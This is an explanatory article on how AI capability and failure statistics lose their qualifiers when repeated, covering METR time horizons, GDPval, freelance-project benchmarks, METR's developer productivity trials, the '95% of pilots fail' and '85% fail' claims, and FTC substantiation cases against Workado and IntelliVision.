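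The emergency study had 76 cases, so the gap between 67% and 55% is nine patients. The model was about 1.2 times as accurate as the doctors. This ratio can't be compared directly with Microsoft's because the model, the doctors and the definition of a correct answer were all different. The study does support the view that AI can outperform doctors on more ordinary cases, though by much less than four to one. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the study couldn't show whether the model's advice would have improved their care.

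Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reports that the company gave no start date, but 박 writes that the work has already begun. If the hospital enrols patients as they arrive, some will have nothing serious, so the researchers can count false alarms, which the benchmark couldn't measure.

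## "AI can work alone for hours" and "AI beats professionals"

Microsoft scored doctors and its AI system by the share of cases each got right, whereas METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models in hours. METR's graph of the results is one of the best known in AI. The hours are how long a skilled person needs for the kind of task that the model succeeds at about half the time. People who repeat the figures often mistake them for how long AI can work alone, and say that it can now do so for five hours, or for a week.

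### How METR gets from tasks to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a particular type of file from a list of four. One of the longest, which takes eight hours, is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

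Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock. The team averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean, and estimated the length of 21 tasks itself. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and software scored the results. Since models fail more often on longer tasks, the team could fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

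Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

Take Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

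t = h / 4^(1/β).

With h at 289 minutes and t at 27, β is about 0.58, and the curve gives these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person needs | Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The same model's horizon is therefore either almost five hours or under half an hour, depending on how often it has to succeed. The curve would give a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes, but the tests contain too little data to support a figure for such high success rates.

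Opus 4.5's horizon shrinks unusually sharply when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. For earlier models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Part of the difference may come from the shape of the fitted curve. In a March technical note, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a simpler model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. The 80% horizon is then always about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Under all of these assumptions, requiring 80% success cuts the horizon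 by at least two thirds.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for some tasks. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, points out that some are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot.

A model can also succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Somebody who knows which tasks fall into which group can get much more out of the model than they would expect from a 50% success rate.

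### What "AI can work for five hours" leaves out

Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person five hours may take a model an hour or less. Other tests report the model's own time. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. A reader who sees "40 minutes" from OpenAI and "five hours" from METR could easily think that both describe how long a model can keep working.

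Some AI agents run for hours, but that doesn't prove they have a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are harder to split up. One example is tracking down a fault in a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem.

METR's human baseline comes from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that rate, 40 hours of work for a newcomer would take someone who knew the project about two to eight hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the sample of people was very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic.

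The kind of work makes an even bigger difference. METR's January note reports similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a five-hour horizon for software would therefore have a horizon of roughly 3 to 8 minutes for such work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that software can't score. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

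The version people share also drops the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top was 11 times the bottom. The METR author wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The uncertainty is large partly because there are few long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original set were between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025. A model that solved seven of 14 tasks would have a 95% Wilson interval of 27% to 73% for its success rate. METR's curve also uses the shorter and longer tasks, which helps only if the curve has the right shape.

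### How the graph's meaning changed

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", as quoted in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The Star reports that optimists cite it as evidence that machines with general human abilities are close, people worried about AI safety see it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart measures none of these things. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark Thompson repeats in an essay on the chart's myths.

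Even specialists have shortened the definition. The summary in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* bases a model's score on the "longest task that the model can complete", but the method further down the page uses the 50% curve. By the calculation above, Opus 4.5 would complete about a third of 16-hour tasks, so its longest completed task could be far longer than its horizon.

News reports have also changed what the growth rate means. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described this as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months. On Opus 4.5's curve, doubling the horizon without changing β would raise the chance of success on a 4-hour-49-minute task from 50% to 60%, which few people would call twice as good. METR also warned in its January note that doubling the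 horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over.

Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

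### The horizons of 2026

The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reported that the longest horizon was 12 hours by early 2026 and that METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. METR (2026) said in its March note that correcting a calculation error had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that the existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

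On 20 November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. His headline was *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, followed by a warning that AI still fails on judgment. The headline makes clear that the week is human time, but it omits how often the models succeed and that most of METR's tasks involve software.

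The new tasks support his warning. METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when software can check each answer, but this is much harder when the task is choosing a research question. The same article, which relies on an MIT Technology Review report, says the original graph showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months for the whole period since 2019, and the four-month rate describes recent models.

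In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the companies' own data to dispute METR's chart. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure those longer horizons; Naam took them from an estimate based on the models' scores on a different index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. But the gap is consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks. The comparison suggests that the chart is a poor guide to research inside an AI company, which it was never designed to measure. It doesn't show that the chart's figures for self-contained tasks are wrong.

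None of this eliminates the trend. Requiring 80% success shortens every horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% (204 days) as at 50% (207 days). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Systematic errors in those times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. He could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

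If METR's horizons were all ten times too long for some kind of real work, AI would reach any given horizon in that work about 3.3 doublings later than the graph suggests. That is a delay of about 23 months at the pace of 2019 to 2025, or about a year if horizons double every 3.6 months. A qualifier that greatly lowers the estimate of what a model can do today may therefore only modestly delay the date when a later model is expected to do the same work.

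### GDPval and the value of a tie

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers much more than software. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. They based the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task ends in a deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Graders who know the occupation compare the model's deliverable with a professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

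Developers can then add the wins and ties together. Suppose graders make 100 comparisons, and the model wins 30, ties 40 and loses 30. The developer can truthfully announce that its model "beats or ties professionals 70% of the time". But the professionals also beat or tie the model 70% of the time, and each side wins only 30%. Readers need separate figures for wins and ties to tell this result from one in which the model wins 70 and loses 30.

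A writer who turns such a score into "AI outperforms experts at most jobs" counts ties as wins and treats a percentage of comparisons as a percentage of jobs. A model could reach 70% overall by doing very well in 25 occupations and badly in the other 19, or by doing moderately well in all of them. The public part of GDPval has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation. If a model won three of an occupation's five tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its win rate would be 23% to 88%, which is far too wide to conclude that it outperforms people in that occupation.

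A deliverable is also only part of a job, because someone has usually decided what the client needs and gathered the files before a GDPval task begins. Patwardhan and colleagues claimed only that the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality", and they expected savings to come from models working under human oversight. They also offered an automated grader, so a reader needs to know whether people or software awarded a given score.

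The paper's claim was still strong for 2025. If experienced professionals can't choose between an AI's report and a colleague's, the AI has done something valuable, and a tie may be all a business wants if the AI's version is cheaper. The paper doesn't cover the stronger models of late 2026.

### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Its score is the share of projects where the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's, so here too a tie counts as a success. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

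That progress has made older summaries badly out of date. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) described AI as "still failing at 95%+ of remote freelance projects". If the figure came from the Remote Labor Index, as the wording suggests, the best model's failure rate on that benchmark had fallen to 59% seven months later. Repeating the 95% figure without its date now makes AI look much weaker than it is. But a model that fails on most projects still can't simply replace the freelancers who did them.

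Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that no model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. However, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. A headline could truthfully say that Fable 5.2 scored about 82% on real research work or that it failed to meet the standard on every task.

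The staff graded the work by hand and found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. "As good as a professional" would be true of that result if the professional is the contractor, but false if it is an Epoch AI employee. Few outsiders would meet the employees' standard, because the employees know what their own organisation wants.

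### Why one generation of models gets such different scores

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | mostly self-contained software tasks | reaching a set target, half the time | about a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |
| GDPval | single deliverables from 44 occupations | graders prefer the model's version or call a tie | "approaching" experts (best models of 2025) |
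| Remote Labor Index | whole freelance projects | at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch AI | the group's own research work | meeting its standard for employees | no task passed; average about 82% (Fable 5.2) |

These results don't contradict each other, and all but GDPval's come from models released between September and November 2026. METR's tasks specify exactly what the model has to do, and software can check most of the answers. A freelance client or a research manager may reject work for a fault that no automatic check would catch. METR found the same thing in follow-up work, where models' scores dropped substantially once graders judged the whole result.

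Large projects also have more parts that can go wrong. Suppose a client wants ten things from a project and will reject it if any one of them is poor. If a model does each part well 90% of the time, independently of the others, a grader who gives partial credit will score its work at 90% on average, but the client will accept only about 35% of its projects (0.9¹⁰).

This arithmetic also means that a low score can rise quickly. A model that does each part well 70% of the time would complete about 3% of these ten-part projects, and at 92% it would complete 43%. Real projects are less tidy, but those two totals are close to the best scores on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 and November 2026. A model that still fails most projects may therefore be doing nearly all of the parts well, and a fairly small improvement could let it finish most projects.

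## Figures that make AI look worse: "95% of pilots fail" and "19% slower"

Figures that make AI look bad also often lose their qualifiers when people repeat them. The claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail depends on a demanding definition of success. The claim that 85% of AI projects fail began as a forecast about biased results. The claim that AI makes programmers 19% slower comes from a careful experiment with the AI tools of early 2025.

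### "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing"

In August 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, released *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how companies were using generative AI. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a Fortune article published on 18 August, covered it under a headline saying that 95% of companies' pilots "are failing". Tech shares fell sharply that week. Kahn (2025) wrote in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that traders were reacting to the report and to Sam Altman's remarks about an AI bubble, but he thought they had been looking for a reason to sell.

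The researchers worked from January to June 2025. They held 52 interviews with people from different organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, according to Virtualization Review (2025). Estrada instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and Kahn repeated her numbers three days later. Estrada had interviewed the report's lead author, so the larger numbers may have come from him or from an earlier draft, but neither writer explains them.

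The report's definition of success is strict. Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025) quotes it as finding that 5% of pilots "are extracting millions in value", while the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Estrada says the successful 5% achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". A pilot that saved a company $200,000 would meet neither description, but few managers would call it a failure. A pilot can also have benefits that nobody measures, or that appear only after the study ends.

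Another result in the same report is hard to reconcile with the 95% failure rate. AI tools that companies bought from vendors succeeded about 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves succeeded a third as often, or about 22%. If every pilot was either bought or built, and success meant the same thing throughout, the overall success rate would have to be between 22% and 67%, not 5%. The report must have used a looser definition of success for this comparison or counted a different set of projects. A journalist could have drawn the headline "Two thirds of bought AI tools succeed" from the same document.

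The denominator is also unclear. The sentence about "millions in value" refers to pilots, but Estrada writes that AI is falling short for 95% of *companies* in the data. A company with one very profitable pilot and nine useless ones would count as a success in a tally of companies, but would add nine failures and one success to a tally of pilots. If the 5% is a share of the 52 organisations interviewed, it is two or three of them, and the 95% Wilson interval for three out of 52 is 2% to 16%.

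Later versions changed the denominator again. Redmond Channel Partner's headline refers to investments, but its first paragraph refers to "95 percent of businesses", which would include businesses that have never tried AI. In *The $40 Billion Infrastructure Gap*, Sidhu applies the figure to money, writing that "19 out of 20 dollars" had no effect on profits "whatsoever". But pilots differ in cost. If 19 pilots cost $100,000 each and fail, and one costs $2 million and succeeds, 95% of the pilots have failed but just over half the money has gone to the one that succeeded.

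The report mostly blamed a "learning gap" rather than the quality of the models. Tools such as ChatGPT worked well for individuals, but they didn't adapt to a company's way of working, and companies didn't know how to fit them in. NANDA develops protocols for networks of AI agents that can learn and work together. Kahn points out that it might benefit from suggesting that current methods fail and that agents using its protocol would do better, but he saw no sign that this interest had skewed the results.

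### How a Gartner forecast became a failure rate

The claim that 85% of AI projects fail is older and probably comes from a February 2018 press release by the research firm Gartner. Gartner (2018) predicted that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes due to bias in data, algorithms or the teams" managing them. The release gives no method for the estimate. Only 4% of the chief information officers in Gartner's survey had put AI into use at the time, so there were few projects to learn from.

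A project can deliver erroneous outcomes and still succeed. A bank's fraud detector may wrongly block some customers because of biased data and still save the bank a lot of money. Gartner also didn't specify how many errors a project had to make to count, so the forecast would be hard to check even now.

The wording had changed by about the end of that year. Chrissy Kidd wrote in *Why does Gartner predict up to 85% of AI projects*, a post on the software company BMC's blog, that 85% of projects "won't deliver for CIOs" and that only three in 20 would succeed. The post still presents this as a prediction. Kidd cites two news articles, not Gartner's release, so the new wording may have come from one of them.

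On 20 June 2019 the technology company Pactera (2019) announced a white paper "revealing" that 85% of AI projects "ultimately fail to deliver on their intended promises to business". The forecast was now being stated as a fact, three and a half years before the end of the period it covered. Pactera's announcement doesn't describe any count of failed projects. The survey it describes asked technology companies at a private event in Seattle about machine translation. AIwire's *AI Failure* (2019) paraphrased the paper as finding that up to 85% of projects "founder after failing to impress CIOs", which resembles Kidd's wording. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that Pactera was repeating a version of Gartner's forecast.

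The same day, DeNisco Rayome (2019) reported Pactera's number in *Why 85% of AI projects fail*, on the news site TechRepublic, and grouped it with the paper's "findings". Her headline doesn't mention Pactera, which sells help with AI projects and had a reason to stress how often they go wrong. Packt's book chapter *Avoiding AI failure* later traced the claim to Gartner's sentence and suggested there may have been "some poetic license".

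Gartner's own surveys found more favourable results for AI projects. Gartner (2018) reported in September that about 70% of 307 digital commerce organisations using or piloting AI called their projects very or extremely successful. Four years later, Gartner (2022) found that 54% of AI projects, on average, went from pilot to production. Neither survey tests the forecast, because a project can reach production, or be called successful, and still produce biased results. But if 85% of projects had failed outright, at least 39 of every 54 that reached production would have had to fail afterwards.

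A similar figure has been wrongly attributed to the research organisation RAND. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributes the 80% to RAND's own research, which included interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. Those interviews were about why projects fail and couldn't show how often they do. ITPro correctly describes the 80% as coming from research "cited by RAND". ITPro also says AI projects fail twice as often as other technology *projects*, whereas Tom's Hardware says twice as often as other technology *startups*.

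### METR's trial of 16 programmers

The claim that AI makes programmers slower has much better evidence. METR, the non-profit that measures AI's time horizons, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

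Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting the work done with it into more tasks. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

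The team measured the change in completion time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time without AI) − 1

After adjusting for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

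Becker and colleagues admit that "slower" describes this result imprecisely. Taking 19% more time means getting about 16% less done per hour, and cutting the time by 20% would mean getting 25% more done per hour.

The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the slowdown may have been very small. Even then, the developers' own estimates would have been far too optimistic. METR (2025) thought this optimism was the more robust finding and considered leading with it. It reported the slowdown prominently because the effect was real in the study, and hiding it could have reflected the researchers' own views about AI. The team expected people to share the main graph without the paper, so it put details about the developers and projects in the graph's title and subtitle.

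The paper also lists conclusions that the trial does not support:

- that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers
- that AI fails to speed up people in other kinds of work
- that AI will not speed up these same developers in the near future
- that nobody could get a speedup from the existing tools by using them better
- that developers with much more experience of AI would see no speedup
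- that AI did not speed up these developers on any task.

The setting probably explains part of the slowdown. AI slowed the developers more on tasks they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. By contrast, a developer who was new to one tool thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. The result is therefore compatible with large gains for someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

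### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February and warned that they were unreliable.

Some developers had refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do the tedious work themselves. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

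Missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. METR believed the missing tasks and developers were a minority, which limits the bias, but still thought the estimates were probably too low.

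The table puts METR's results for 2025 and early 2026 on the same scale. The speeds for the trials are calculated from the times.

| Evidence | People | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |
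| Work records, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | not given | 1.5 to 13, a soft upper bound |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so on their own they don't establish a speedup. METR still thought, partly from talking to participants, that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates the overall speedup in the data at 6%. Filling in the missing work with deliberately high guesses raises the estimate to 20%.

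The highest numbers in the table come from a different method. METR (2026) had an AI model estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed for work that staff did with Claude Code, then compared those estimates with the time the staff spent. The researcher thought the true gain was substantially lower, since people may use AI most for the jobs where it saves the most time.

Later estimates also point to gains from AI but have other weaknesses. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are self-reports, which can be badly wrong, as the first trial showed. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest answers on value of any group. In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's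 researchers. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Who still cites the 19% as current

A developer who took part in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that anyone citing its result in another three months would be making a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance. The developer also described holding back tasks from the first trial, so the problem that METR reported in 2026 may have affected the 19% figure too.

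Many people kept citing the 19% figure. On 10 March 2026, Moon (2026), in *The AI Productivity Paradox*, compared it with "2026 data" on how many developers use AI, as if both described the same year. A day earlier, on the same blog, Moon had reported METR's update and its view that the gains had grown. Dubach (2026), published that month, also gave the 19% in its key takeaways without a date. By October, Dubach had dated the trial to early 2025 and added that METR's later estimates couldn't reliably establish current gains, but the headline was still "Productivity Hasn't Moved".

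Others exaggerated the update. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained in April about posts claiming that the new study had found an "18% productivity boost". The posts used the better of the two results, which came from only ten developers, and left out both the interval and METR's warning. Readers could also make the opposite mistake, because METR's own phrase, "a speedup of −18%", sounds like a slowdown.

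Some readers missed the correction. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the original result as having been "all over the place", but its writer came across the February update only some time after it appeared. Martínez's correction of OpenAI's bar exam claim also did not reach everyone.

There is no good evidence on whether corrections spread more or less widely for sceptical claims than for promotional ones. These two cases can't settle the question, because METR updated its own figure and published the new data, while the challenge to OpenAI's figure came from an outsider. A fair test would compare many claims of both kinds, with similar audiences and corrections, and count how often people repeated the original claim after the correction.

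As AI improves, an exaggerated claim can become true. The 2016 claim that software recognises faces better than people do, for example, now holds, at least for clear, frontal photographs of strangers. Unfavourable figures that were accurate when researchers measured them usually become less accurate every year, so leaving out the date is more misleading for these figures.

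## Three vendor figures that regulators checked

People who repeat a figure about AI seldom have to prove it, but in the United States a company must have evidence for a figure, known as substantiation, before advertising it. In 2024 and 2025, regulators challenged the accuracy claims of three AI companies: Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text; IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software; and Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records.

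### The evidence has to come before the ad

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has applied this rule for half a century. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Subs* (2011) lists the early rulings. In 1974 the FTC held that making an objective claim without a reasonable basis was deceptive. In 1977 it added that anyone who makes a claim about a product implies that it is more than "mere surmise or wishful thinking".

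A claim can therefore break the law even if it turns out to be true. Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, a company violates the rule if it advertises 98% accuracy before running a test, whatever the test later shows. If the result supports the claim, the agency will often decide the case isn't worth bringing.

The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on what the ad claims. A company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests, and FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, explains that "Two out of three doctors recommend" requires a reliable survey. By the same reasoning, "98.3% accurate" implies that somebody tested the product on enough cases to justify the decimal place. If an ad doesn't suggest a particular level of proof, the FTC considers what evidence experts would think reasonable, how much it would cost and how much harm a false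 claim could do.

Advertisers must also have evidence for what their ads reasonably imply. A company that sells a "98% accurate" tool to marketers implies that the tool is 98% accurate on marketing text. US advertising law applies only to claims a company chooses to make, whereas the European Union's AI law requires providers to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems.

### Workado's 98% and the FTC's 53%

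Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or AI had written a text. The company named ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard in its ads, and claimed that the tool had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. For about a year, it also sold unlimited use of the tool for $49 a month.

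According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company hadn't built the model behind its detector or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. It had used a free model from the web, which two Norwegian students, Sivesind and Winje, had made for a bachelor's thesis on detecting AI-written academic text. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* describes training the model on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On other abstracts it was 98.2% accurate, almost exactly the figure in the ads.

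The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that each test had equal numbers of human and AI texts and that both non-academic figures come from the same test.

| Text | Accuracy | AI texts recognised | Human texts correctly passed |
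|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% | 53.2% | 95.8% |

If those assumptions hold, the model classified human writing almost as accurately outside academia as inside it, and nearly all of the gap came from AI texts that it misclassified as human. It had probably learned how ChatGPT writes a research abstract. An AI-written advertisement has few of the same features, so the model would classify it as human. The students' 98% was a sound result for abstracts, but Workado advertised it for all kinds of text. The students had also published versions of the detector trained partly or wholly on Wikipedia introductions, though those might have failed on marketing text too.

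The FTC's own figure then changed in much the same way. In the complaint, 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that it recognised. In April 2025 the FTC's press release called it the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" and attributed it to "independent testing". The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the students who had made the model. GRC Report's *FTC Orders Workado to Halt Misleading AI Claims* gave 53% in its summary as the tool's "actual accuracy", without mentioning the kind of text.

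In the same press release, an FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint makes that comparison only for customers who want to know whether their own AI-written copy will be detected, and for them 53% is the right figure. Out of 500 human and 500 AI texts, the model would classify 745 correctly, compared with about 500 for a coin toss. It would also wrongly label about 21 of the human texts as AI, compared with about 250 for a coin toss. Even so, 74.5% accuracy is far below the 98% that Workado claimed.

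### What Workado now has to keep on file

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 allows Workado to make claims about how well a product detects AI content, including accuracy figures, only if it already has reliable evidence each time it makes one. That evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, so a test of an old version may not be enough for a new one.

Workado must also keep records of how the tests it relies on were run, including tests run by others. The records must include the reasons for choosing a metric, the sources of the test data, the proportions of each type of text, and the steps taken to keep training data out of the test set. Workado must also explain in them why the test data suits the way customers will use the product. This last requirement addresses the original mistake, since it would be hard to justify testing a tool for marketers on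 research abstracts.

The public may not see any of these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (May 2025) described a requirement that the company post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although one of its definitions still refers to the provision by title. The FTC wrote that it had issued the order without modifications, so the May notice may have described an earlier draft.

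Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testers. The agency declined. It agreed that independent testing can help substantiate a claim, but thought the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint.

### IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision, a California company, makes face recognition software that its parent company has built into home security products. From late 2018 to early 2024, it advertised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". It also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. Quartz reported that a fact sheet on the company's website listed accuracy "as high as +99%". Even if true, that figure would have been weak evidence that its software was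 among the most accurate, because Google's FaceNet had passed 99% on Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2015.

The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision disputes the company's "millions of faces" claim. It alleges that IntelliVision trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then used technology to create several variants of each image. With 20 variants per person, for example, the company would have had two million images but still only 100,000 different faces. Variants can help software cope with changes in lighting or angle, but they can't show it what other people look like, which a buyer worried about bias would expect from "millions of faces".

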